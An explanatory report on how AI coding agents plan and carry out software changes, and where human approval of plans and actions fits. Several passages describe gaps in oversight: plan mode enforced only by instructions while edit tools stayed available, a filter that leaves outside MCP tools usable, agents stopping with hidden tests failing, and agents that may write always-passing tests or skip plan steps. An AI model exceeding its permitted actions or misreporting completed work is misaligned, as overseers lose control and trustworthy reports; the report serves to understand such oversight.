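# AI coding agents that plan and carry out software changes, and where human approval fits

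## What a coding agent is and how it works through a task

A coding agent is a program that takes a software task stated in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing login test", and works on it by reading, editing and running code. Two of the best known are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Each sends the output of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to software that can open files and run commands, then returns the results to the model. These tools spread quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22 to 29 percent had adopted one by February 2026.

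### Some facts of software work

A software project lives in a repository: its stored files together with the history of their changes. Programmers who want to see what a change does rarely reread whole files. They look at the difference between two versions, or diff, which shows the lines that go and the lines that come. Here is one from a program that stores bookmarks:

```
--- a/search.py
+++ b/search.py
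@@ -41,2 +41,2 @@
 def search(text):
-    return find_bookmarks(matching=text)
+    return find_bookmarks(matching=text, deleted=False)
```

The minus sign marks the old line, and the plus sign marks the new one. The header between the @ signs gives the position and the number of lines. After this change, a search skips bookmarks that the user has deleted.

Programmers also write tests, small programs that run part of the project and compare the result with the expected one. A test for the search function might save a bookmark, search for its title and fail if the search returns nothing. A type check reads the code without running it and reports places where one part passes another the wrong kind of value, such as text where a date belongs.

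When a change is ready, its author opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it joins the main version of the code. Colleagues read the diff, a server runs the tests, and someone merges the change into the main version. Deployment then puts that version on the machines people use. Before the merge, throwing away a bad change loses only the work that went into it. After deployment, the change may have altered users' data, and going back to the old code does not restore that data.

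### How an agent differs from code completion

Robbes and colleagues define a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. The programmer gives an agent a goal, whereas earlier assistants, such as the first versions of GitHub Copilot, completed code. The programmer opened a file and typed the beginning of a function, and the model proposed the next line or block. The programmer had already decided where the change belonged and could judge the suggestion immediately.

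Letting the model choose its own steps moves much of the work, and of the room for error, from the user to the agent. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source agents for *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) and considers who drives the loop arguably the most fundamental difference among them. In one of them, Aider, the user picks the files and the model only writes the edits. In nine of the 13, the model chooses every step, including where to look. Looking in the wrong place is the user's mistake in Aider but the agent's in those nine, and someone then has to notice it.

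### The model and the harness

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, manages the text that reaches it and enforces limits. The paper compares the source code of eleven systems and divides the harness into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context management, safety controls, coordination of additional agents, and ways for users to add features.

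The amount of code these parts need varies widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, has one tool and no additional agents. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The scores come from different models and dates, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they suggest that an agent needs little harness code to complete a task. The large systems use their extra code for safety, error recovery, cost control and extensions.

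Safety controls belong in the harness because it can enforce a rule even when the model ignores its instructions. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a teaching agent of 1,471 lines. During development, its model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read. Valente added a standing instruction to read every file before modifying it, which works only when the model follows it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that puts the same rule into code. Its edit tool refuses to change a file that the agent has not read in the current session, and this check applies to every edit made through that tool.

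This also means an agent can change while its model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that harnesses change much faster than models, and that a harness update can alter the available tools, how the agent manages its context and when the loop ends.

### One turn of the loop

A turn is one pass through the loop. (OpenAI uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which may take hundreds of passes.)

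The turn begins when the harness assembles the model's input. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness must send everything relevant each time. In Codex, the first input contains general instructions, tool descriptions, a note on when to ask for permission, any instructions specific to the user or the project, the current folder and finally the user's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The permission note also describes the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach.

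The model then generates a reply, which may contain some reasoning and usually contains one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for one action, such as reading `main.py`. The model cannot carry out the action itself, so the harness extracts the request and checks whether it may run. If the settings require it, the harness also shows the user a permission prompt, which is a request to allow that one call. Once the call is allowed, the harness runs it and adds the result to the history, which becomes the input of the next turn.

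The pseudocode below condenses the loop that *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives for Codex and similar agents. This report adds the permission check and the limits.

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request

repeat:
    if history is too long:
        history = shorten(history)

    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool calls:
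        show reply to the user
        stop

    for each tool call in reply:
        if the call needs permission and does not get it:
            result = "permission refused"
        else:
            result = run(call)      # may be an error message
        add result to history

    if the limit on turns, time or money is reached:
        stop
```

Anthropic's documentation page *Agent loop* describes an example in which the agent is asked to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. In the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second it reads the file and its tests. In the third it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth reply contains only text reporting the fix, so the loop ends. The full record of such a run, with its reasoning, tool calls and results, is called the agent's trajectory.

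In most agents, the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so the model's own output determines whether the work is treated as finished. Valente gave Ark ten small maintenance tasks and ran hidden tests on the results. Eight passed. The two that failed had still passed the project's own tests, so nothing in the agent's history pointed to a problem. Ten tasks, run once each, are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can stop without having completed the task correctly. A few harnesses try to make this less likely. Hermes, one of the systems Barbaste and colleagues compare, makes the agent continue if it gives a final answer after changing code without producing fresh evidence that the code works.

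### Tools, and which of them can change something

Rombaut counted between zero and 37 tools per agent. The number depends mostly on how finely developers divide the same functions into tools. Every agent whose model controls the loop can read, search and edit files and run commands. The table lists Claude Code's tools by their names in Anthropic's *Tools reference* and shows which calls need a person's permission in Manual mode, for files inside the project folder.

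| Tool | What it does | What it can change | Permission prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns the contents of a file | Nothing | No |
| Grep, Glob | Search file contents and file names | Nothing | No |
| Edit | Replaces part of a file | Files | Yes |
| Bash | Runs a shell command, that is, a typed instruction to the operating system | Whatever the command can reach | Yes, except for a set of read-only commands |
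| WebFetch | Fetches a web page | Nothing in the project, but it contacts an outside server | Yes |
| ExitPlanMode | Presents a plan for approval | Ends the planning phase | Yes |

The shell tool is difficult to classify because it can run tests, delete a folder, send code to a server or alter a live database. A harness that treats harmless and harmful commands differently therefore has to examine the command itself, not just the tool's name. Mini-SWE-Agent does everything through the shell, including reading and editing files.

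How easily a person can undo an action also matters. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the harness saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. No such copy exists for actions that affect remote systems, such as databases and deployments, so the only protection comes before the call runs.

### When the history outgrows the context window

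Every turn adds text, and a model can take only a limited amount into account at one time. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long test report or a few large files can use thousands of tokens in one turn.

Fan and colleagues' harness deals with this in two stages. When the history passes 60 percent of the usable window, the harness replaces bulky old tool results with short placeholders. If the history still exceeds 85 percent, a separate call to the model condenses the oldest events into a running summary. The original task and the most recent turns stay word for word. The harness uses placeholders first because a summary requires another model call. Claude Code also tries measures that take less computation before it summarises. Seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied summarise once the history reaches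 some threshold. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that this threshold is about 80 percent of the window for Claude Code and about 90 percent for Codex, in the versions it tested.

Practitioners call all this compaction, and it loses information. Tirmazi and colleagues give a small example in which an agent has to fix an error in `main.py`. It reads the file, applies a correction and runs the tests, whose output is so long that the history no longer fits and something has to be removed. Without the test output, the agent may not know what still fails; without its earlier reasoning, it may lose track of the fix it had chosen; and without the request, it may lose the goal.

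An agent could write a new summary for every request from the complete record, which it usually keeps on disk. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, condensing a history of 800,000 tokens into a summary of 100,000 would cost about 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes each time. Agents therefore carry the summary forward, and later summaries condense earlier ones.

Tirmazi and colleagues also measured the loss in one extreme case. They placed 15,000 items in the context, told Anthropic's compaction service that the only later questions would be whether a given item was among them, and then asked. The error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing membership, did far better at the same size. The experiment shows that a summary can lose exact details even when the summariser is told what will be asked. It does not measure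 how often compaction spoils real work, since coding sessions rarely consist of 15,000 unrelated items. A user's early instruction to leave one folder alone is also an exact detail, and Anthropic warns that instructions from the beginning of a conversation may get lost. It advises putting lasting rules in a project file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness sends again with every request.

### Errors and repetition

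A failed tool call does not normally end the run. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the error message becomes the result of the call, and the model can correct a file name or try another command in the next turn. Claude Code handles a refused permission prompt in the same way. The refusal stops only that action, and the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach to the same goal or reports that it could not proceed.

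If the model's reply is malformed, Ark requests a corrected reply once and stops if that fails too. It also fixes a common error in diffs, where the changed lines are right but the line counts in the header are wrong.

A model may also keep repeating a failing call. Fan and colleagues' harness adds a reminder to change approach after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical failures. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical calls, OpenCode asks the user after three, and Claude Code and Codex have no automatic detection. Checks for identical calls take little computation, but they miss an agent that varies its command slightly each time while pursuing the same wrong idea.

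### An example: recoverable delete

Suppose a small web application keeps people's bookmarks, each with an address, a title and some tags. At present the Delete button erases the bookmark from the database, and a slip of the finger is final. The owner asks a coding agent to make deletion recoverable, with these requirements:

- A user can restore a deleted bookmark.
- A user can also delete it permanently.
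- While it is deleted, it appears in no ordinary view and in no search result.

The feature requires changes throughout the application. The database now has to mark bookmarks as deleted instead of erasing them. The programming interface, the set of requests that the screens and other programs can send to the server, needs new requests for restoring a bookmark and for deleting it permanently. The screens need a place to show deleted bookmarks, with one button to restore a bookmark and another to delete it permanently.

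The third requirement causes most of the difficulty because it affects all the code that reads bookmarks: the front page, the page for each tag, the number beside the tag's name, and the search. If the agent forgets one of these, the program still runs without an error message but shows a bookmark that should be gone. One of Ark's two failures came from a similar oversight. Asked to rename a function, the agent changed the definition and the visible test but missed other places that still used the old name.

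### From the request to running software

The table shows such a change from start to finish. A plan here is the agent's written proposal of what it will change, where and in what order, and how it will check the result.

| Step | What comes out | What a person may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A goal in words | |
| Study of the repository | File contents and search results in the agent's history | |
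| Planning | A written plan | The plan, before the project changes |
| Edits and commands | Changed files, test results | Single actions, before each one runs |
| Automatic checks | A pass or a list of failures | |
| Pull request | The complete diff with a description | The finished change, before the merge |
| Merge | A new main version | |
| Deployment | Running software | |

All three approvals are optional, and products combine them differently. Ark requests approval once, after showing the complete diff and before applying it. SuperCoder, the agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), has separate modes for questions, planning and coding, and can write files or run commands only in coding mode. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files, and a Manual mode, which requires approval before edits and shell commands. Recent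 versions start interactive sessions in Auto mode, where most actions are reviewed by an approval classifier, a model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person.

The owner of the bookmark manager would see something different at each point. The plan might list the front page and the search but leave out the tag pages, and an attentive owner could notice this before the agent writes any code. A permission prompt might show a command that alters the database, which the owner can stop if it names the wrong database, though the prompt shows little of the rest of the work. The pull request shows every line that the agent changed, but not the tag page that it should have changed and never opened.

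## From a request to a written plan

The bookmark owner's request describes a result but doesn't name the files to change or cover every case, such as what should happen when someone saves an address that is already among the deleted bookmarks. The agent has to settle such points before it can write a useful plan. It can search the repository, ask the owner or make an assumption.

### How the agent studies the code

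The agent studies the code mostly by searching and reading. For recoverable delete, it might search for the word "delete" and find `delete_bookmark()`, a function that erases a row from the database. It then searches for that name to see which parts of the program call the function, reads those parts, and searches again for the names it finds there. This shows which code depends on which, and therefore what a change could break.

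A text search only finds code that contains the search words. In the bookmark manager, the front page and the search page both get their bookmarks from the function `find_bookmarks()`, so a search for that name finds both. Suppose the tag pages query the database directly and never mention that function. The agent will find them if it also searches for the name of the database table, but otherwise it may never open their file.

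The agent also looks for conventions, or ways the project already solves similar problems. For example, the application might keep the records of closed accounts and enter a date in a `closed_at` column. A `deleted_at` column for bookmarks would follow the same pattern, so programmers who know the first would understand the second. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) write in *Spec Kit Agents* that agents in large, changing repositories often remain "context blind", which leads them to call functions that don't exist and violate the project's architecture.

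*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) describes a Claude Code prompt that divides planning into four phases. The agent first reads the relevant code and asks the user questions. It then designs an approach. In the third phase, it rereads the most important files, checks its design against the original request and asks about anything still unclear. Finally, it writes the plan, which should contain only the recommended approach, include the paths of the main files to change and be short enough to scan quickly. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the documentation for the coding agent CoCo Desktop, describes a similar format: findings from the code, typically three to eight steps, a way to verify the work and the three to five most important files.

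### A plan for recoverable delete

A plan for the bookmark manager could look like this:

```
GOAL
Make the deletion of bookmarks recoverable.

The `delete_bookmark()` function in `store.py` erases the database row. Both `home.py` and `search.py` call `find_bookmarks()`, which is also in `store.py`. Closed accounts keep their row and get a date in `closed_at`.

ASSUMPTIONS
- Deleted bookmarks stay until the user deletes them permanently.
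- Saving the address of a deleted bookmark creates a new bookmark.

STEPS
1. Add a deleted_at column to the bookmarks table.  (migrations/014.sql)
2. Make delete_bookmark() enter a date. Add functions that
   restore a bookmark or erase it for good.         (store.py)
3. Give find_bookmarks() an option to leave out
   deleted bookmarks, and use it on both pages.     (store.py, home.py, search.py)
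4. Add requests for restoring and erasing.          (api.py)
5. Add a screen of deleted bookmarks, two buttons.  (deleted.html)

CHECKS
- A deleted bookmark is absent from the front page and the search.
- Restoring a bookmark brings back its title, address and tags.
- Permanent deletion removes the row.
- All existing tests still pass.
```

The plan is easy to read and mostly right, but it leaves out the tag pages and the number beside each tag's name. The agent searched for calls to `find_bookmarks()` but not for the table. The plan's checks cover only the two pages the agent found, so they could all pass while a tag page still shows deleted bookmarks.

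The owner had asked more broadly that a deleted bookmark not appear in any ordinary view or search result. If the plan included that request word for word, it would be an acceptance criterion, a condition written before work starts that the finished change must meet. The agent would have to find out which views exist to check it. If the agent instead bases its check on its own list of files, it has no reason to look beyond them.

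### How plan mode holds back edits

A user could ask for a plan and tell the agent not to change anything yet. In December 2025 Ronacher found that Claude Code's plan mode did little more than this. The harness added a prompt telling the agent not to make edits, commits or any other changes to the system, and repeated the reminder during the session. Ronacher found nothing else that enforced the restriction. The editing tools remained available, and the agent apparently used one of them to write the plan, an ordinary text file in a separate folder. Only the final screen, which presents the plan and asks for approval, would be hard for a user to reproduce by typing.

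The current version is stricter. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permissions. In those sessions, almost no planning command leads to a permission prompt or a review by the approval classifier, so the user depends largely on the model following its instructions. This exception may partly explain why Ronacher's findings differ, since Ronacher habitually ran Claude Code with all permissions granted. Anthropic may also have changed the harness since then.

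Other products put the limit in different places. The table compares Claude Code with CoCo Desktop, Continue and Cursor, using Continue's *What is Plan mode?* and Cursor's *Plan mode* for the last two.

| Product | File edits during planning | Commands during planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Blocked, except where the user can bypass permissions | Read-only commands run; others need the classifier or the user |
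| CoCo Desktop | Unavailable | Read-only commands and database queries |
| Continue | Unavailable, because the harness removes the tools | None |
| Cursor | Not specified; the user starts the coding with a Build button | Not specified |

Removing a tool is the most dependable of these methods, because the model can't call a tool that the harness doesn't provide. But Continue's filter removes only the built-in tools that write. It keeps every tool that outside services supply through MCP, a standard for connecting such services to an agent. If one of those tools can create or close tickets in a company's issue tracker, the filter doesn't appear to block it.

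Strict limits also reduce what the agent can learn. Snowflake bars installing and building software in plan mode and recommends the ordinary mode for running tests. An agent under those rules can read the code that seems to cause a bug but can't run the program to confirm it, so its plan may rest on a wrong diagnosis. Claude Code permits more commands and catches more of these errors early, but it has to judge each command.

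### Specifications, designs and task lists

Some workflows replace the single plan with several documents. A specification states what the software must do, a technical design explains how the software will do it, and a task list divides the work into pieces. For the bookmark manager, the specification would state that no ordinary view shows a deleted bookmark, the design would specify the `deleted_at` column, and one task would be to add that column.

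Practitioners call this spec-driven development. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) defines it as treating the specification, rather than the conversation with the agent, as the document that governs the work. Two well-known tools for it are GitHub's Spec Kit, released in September 2025, and Amazon Web Services' Kiro. Spec Kit leads the agent through four stages named Specify, Plan, Tasks and Implement, where "Plan" means the technical design.

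Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, gives the main argument for the extra work of writing a specification. A model can write code that behaves differently each time it receives the same request, and a precise specification leaves fewer details open that may vary between attempts. It also stays on disk, where the agent can reread it after compaction has shortened the conversation. Farrag also concludes that specification discipline, not model capability, is what limits dependable software development with AI. The evidence for this is a review of 67 sources by one research team and a four-month pilot in three industry teams, which Farrag calls illustrative.

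It takes time to write the documents, check them and keep them consistent with one another. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes a case in which an agent refined its specification against the existing code in 14 cycles, implemented it in one go and then compared the result with the specification in another 17 cycles. These 31 cycles fixed 201 defects before a human ran the program. No second team built the same program from an ordinary plan, so nobody can tell whether the specification saved work overall.

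Good documents don't help if the agent misreads them. *From Prompt to Process* (2026) compares six such frameworks and describes this dependence on the agent's interpretation as Spec Kit's greatest weakness. Taghavi and Bhavani tried to reduce this dependence by making the agent search the repository before each stage and check each document against what it found. Over 128 runs on 32 features, this raised quality, as judged by a language model, by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, a small but statistically significant gain. They compared two versions of a specification-first workflow, so the result doesn't show how either version compares with a plain request.

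### What a plan does for the agent itself

It is easier to measure whether a plan still helps when no person reads it. Fan and colleagues ran the same agent with planning switched on and off. With planning on, the model had instructions to write a plan before acting and a tool for updating it, and the harness added the current version to the model's input on every turn. With planning off, the harness removed all of this. Nobody approved the plans, which were closer to a to-do list than to the document above.

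The main test was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 bug reports, all from Python projects. The agent receives a report and the repository as it was before the fix. Its change counts as a success if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the other tests still pass. The table gives the success rate and the mean cost per task for four models.

| Model | Success, planning off | Success, planning on | Cost, off | Cost, on |
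|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Planning raised the weakest model's success rate by 11.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, it cut the cost by about 30 percent and lowered success rates by 2.0 and 0.4 points. Of the four changes in success rate, only the weakest model's is statistically significant. The weakest model also gained the most on a second benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, but with so few tasks, none of the differences is significant.

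The trajectories show why the effect depends on the model. The smallest model often ended the loop far too early by replying without a tool call. Without planning, 69 percent of its runs ended before it had edited anything, and half of them lasted no more than five turns. With planning, the share without an edit fell to 28 percent. Seeing a list of unfinished steps on every turn evidently kept the model working.

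By contrast, the strongest models found and fixed the bug with or without a plan, but they spent longer checking their work without one. Planning shortened the median run of Nemotron-3 550B from 108 turns to 74, mostly by reducing these checks. Fan and colleagues call the checks redundant, and the nearly unchanged success rates support that. But a two-point drop is still ten tasks out of 500, and with one run per task the experiment can't show whether a few of the checks were useful.

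OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives flawed tests as one reason the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI audited 27.6 percent of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about one in six problems in the whole set. The flawed tests lower every score in the table, but both conditions faced the same tests, so the comparison between them should be less affected.

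A larger limitation is that these models are well behind the best. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, the leading agents in a ranking by Scale Labs succeed more than 99 percent of the time, so planning can hardly raise their success rate. If planning still helps such agents, it should lower their costs or improve their results on tasks where the request leaves out something important.

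### Errors that begin with the request

Some errors come from wording. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) treats the prompt as a software requirement and names three kinds of ambiguity that earlier research found most likely to cause misreadings. All three could easily occur in requests about bookmarks:

- In "hide old bookmarks and tags", the word "old" may or may not apply to the tags.
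- In "if a restored bookmark has lost its tag, show it in red", "it" could mean the bookmark or the tag.
- In "remove bookmarks from users without tags", either the bookmarks or the users may lack tags.

Other errors come from facts that no file contains. Suppose the company has promised its users that it will erase deleted data within 30 days. The old Delete button met that deadline automatically, so no programmer had reason to mention it in the code. The plan's first assumption, that deleted bookmarks stay until the user removes them, would break the promise. Colleagues know about the promise, but the agent can't discover it by searching the files.

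The agent wrote this assumption down, so an attentive owner could object to it. An assumption is harder to catch when the agent doesn't recognise it as one. The agent also assumed that `find_bookmarks()` supplies every view, but it never considered the alternative, so it didn't include this in the plan's list of assumptions.

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured how often such gaps lead to failure. They collected 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 repositories and used the developers' discussions and final code to reconstruct the requirements that the original requests had left unstated. Each task had 4.5 of these on average. In one example, a program removed spaces when importing TSV files, even when the user had turned that behavior off. The unstated requirement was that the fix leave the related CSV format unchanged.

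Zhou and colleagues then ran Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, OpenCode, each with six models. The agents solved 31.5 percent of the tasks on average. In most combinations of agent and model, the largest group of failures began with a missed requirement. These failures made up 24.5 to 46.0 percent of all runs, while those that began with faulty planning made up 5.5 to 17.8 percent. A language model assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the run went wrong, so a run with both a missed requirement and a later error counted as a missed requirement. The model's labels matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases.

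The same study compared reference plans with what the agents worked out before coding. The reference plans averaged about two steps but nearly 12 constraints, or conditions the change had to respect. Claude Code's runs covered 80 percent of the places to edit, 65 percent of the method and 42 percent of the constraints and checks. Coverage fell in the same order for the other two agents. A person who reads one of these agents' plans will therefore find it most complete about where the agent will work and least complete about what it must not break.

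However, covering more did not lead to solving more tasks. OpenCode covered the least in all three respects and still solved slightly more tasks than the others. The judge could credit only what an agent said or did, and an agent can respect a constraint without mentioning it. So a constraint missing from a plan is a reason to ask about it, but doesn't prove that the agent will violate it.

How much a gap in a request hurts an agent's work depends on what is missing. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed parts of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, and their agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Error details, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, probably because they point to where the code failed. The drop was much larger in *ClarEval* (2026), where vague instructions cut the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024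 model, from 89 to 9 percent on small programming tasks.

### Asking or assuming

An agent that notices a gap in a request can ask about it, and products provide a tool for this. Until recently, agents used the tool badly. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took tasks that leading models could solve and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One request, for example, required the program to handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean several things. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing information.

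On the software tasks, four leading models of that spring solved between 67 and 85 percent when given all the information, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. When information was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it, they solved between 1 and 9 percent, and asked about roughly a quarter to a third of the missing pieces. The test penalizes not asking as heavily as possible, because each task requires every missing piece and the researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing, whereas in ordinary work some assumptions turn out to be right.

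Models have improved a great deal since. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranks models on the software tasks and database questions combined. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with about 80 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77, while GPT-6 Astra had 65. GPT-5.4, one of the four models from the spring, has just under 10 percent. The scores appear to count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, so scores for a single attempt would be lower.

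The best time for an agent to ask questions is after it has studied the project. On the database questions, Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the request and ask questions but not explore, and the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent. Most gaps only become visible when the agent sees what the request has to fit into. The bookmark agent, for instance, has no reason to ask about tag pages until it knows they exist. Asking before the first edit can also catch a wrong assumption before it spreads into the code.

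Asking at that point can help enormously. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real commissions on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least 4,000 dollars. The agent received an incomplete request, could inspect the files and question a simulated client, and then had to build the software without further help. They tested two models under three conditions:

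| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the middle column shows the effect of asking questions but not how often agents would ask unprompted. The programs were also new, and the existing files contained only some of the details the agents needed. An agent that adds a feature to an established application can find more in the code, so it probably gains less from asking.

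The last column is relevant to Farrag's claim that specifications, not models, are the limit. Complete requirements helped more than any question did, yet both models still failed at least a quarter of the tasks. Neither model is among the strongest available, but these two had trouble writing correct code even when the requirements were complete. Models can also misunderstand the answers they receive. Li and colleagues quizzed nine models about the requirements after the conversation, and the models answered incorrectly on 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

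More questions aren't always better, since few users would put up with 50 of them. Trinh and colleagues therefore score both the share of gaps that an agent asks about and the share of its questions that concern a real gap. They combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 80 percent on the first measure, 8 percent on the second and only 14.5 percent overall.

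Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that extra questions often stopped improving the result and sometimes made it worse, because the answers added irrelevant text to the agent's context. Users also can't usefully answer some questions. They can report which address appears in an error message but usually can't describe the internal state of the program's cache. The researchers trained a small model to ask about details that matter and that users can supply. It matched the results of GPT-5, a much larger model, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The users in this study were also simulated, and they had the complete bug report, which real users don't.

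The products' settings also affect whether the agent asks questions. Claude Code's planning prompt, as Ronacher described it, includes an instruction to ask about anything unclear before finishing the plan. In Auto mode, Anthropic encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly calls for them. A bookmark owner who works in Auto mode and wants the agent to ask about the 30 days can say so in the request or switch to plan mode first.

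## Human approval of the plan

When the agent finishes its plan, the harness shows it to the user and waits. The bookmark owner sees two assumptions, five steps and four checks, and the project is still unchanged. The owner can accept the plan, edit its text, question part of it or reject it. If the owner asks a question or objects, the agent usually revises the plan, and this can repeat until the owner accepts a version.

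Accepting a plan lets the agent start work on what *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) calls "a bounded proposal". It doesn't mean that the plan is right or that the code will match it. An owner who accepts the bookmark plan has agreed to a new column in the bookmarks table, but not to a redesign of user accounts, even if the agent later decides that the accounts have to change too.

Developers work on plans largely to avoid trouble later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One user had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a different one elsewhere hours later. Another wrote the central lines of code and put them in the plan.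 Several split the work into pieces small enough to review and test separately.

They also found it hard to judge how detailed a plan has to be. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent with only that outline writes code for a route with three stops but leaves out a setting the code needs, the length of the break. A reader could easily approve the outline because it mentions the break.

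### Errors that a plan can reveal

The table lists errors that a reader can catch before the agent writes any code, with the easiest to spot at the top.

| Error | In the bookmark manager | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The plan hides deleted bookmarks but offers no way to restore them | The request |
| Wrong scope | The plan also makes deleted tags recoverable, which nobody requested | The request |
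| Poor design | The plan moves deleted bookmarks to a second table, so programmers must make later changes twice | How the project is built |
| Wrong assumption | Deleted bookmarks stay until the user removes them | The promise to erase data within 30 days |
| Missing place | The plan leaves out the tag pages | That the tag pages query the database directly |

The missing tag pages are the hardest to notice because every sentence in the plan can be correct even if the plan leaves them out. Developers interviewed by Felder and colleagues had run into similar gaps. One described a plan that could not work because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

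A person reviewing a plan cannot find mistakes in code that the agent has not yet written. The agent may later restore a bookmark without its tags, write a test that passes whatever the program does, or leave out part of the plan. Someone who approves a plan and then relies on it when judging the result will miss such errors. Five of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues judged the finished work partly by how good the plan had looked and assumed that the agent had followed it.

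### What a rejection rate measures

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely and approve many prompts by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that users are right to allow. Anthropic published the figures in August to explain why a classifier would replace most prompts, so it had an interest in attributing the low rejection rate to reflexive approval.

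Several other differences could contribute to the gap. Users review a plan at a natural pause, and it covers the whole task, whereas prompts interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. People who switch to plan mode presumably want to discuss the approach, and they may reject a plan to ask for a better version. If every user kept revising until a plan was acceptable, a 39 percent rejection rate would mean about two rejections for every three accepted plans, which would be consistent with ordinary editing.

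The rejection rate also doesn't measure whether people reject the right plans. Suppose that 39 of 100 plans contain a serious error. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 39 has the same rejection rate as one who rejects 39 at random, but the random reviewer catches only about 15 of the bad plans and turns away about 24 good ones. Likewise, a 3 percent rejection rate for prompts could be excellent or dangerously low, depending on how many of the commands were harmful. To measure how well people review plans, researchers have to track the outcomes of approved plans or test reviewers on plans with known errors.

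### Atlassian's approved plans

In 2024, the software company Atlassian gave some of its engineers HULA, an agent that writes code only after an engineer has approved its plan. HULA first proposes a list of files to change, which the engineer can correct, and then describes the change it would make to each file. The engineer can edit this plan, add instructions and have HULA rewrite it, or approve it.

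Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, recorded two months of use:

| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer requests a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produces a plan | 527 | 79% |
| The engineer approves it | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produces code | 376 | 87% |
| The engineer opens a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| The team merges it | 56 | 59% |

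Engineers approved 82 percent of the plans, but only about one approved plan in eight led to merged code. The largest drop-off came when they saw the code. Approving a plan took little effort, and the quickest way to find out whether it was any good may have been to have HULA write the code.

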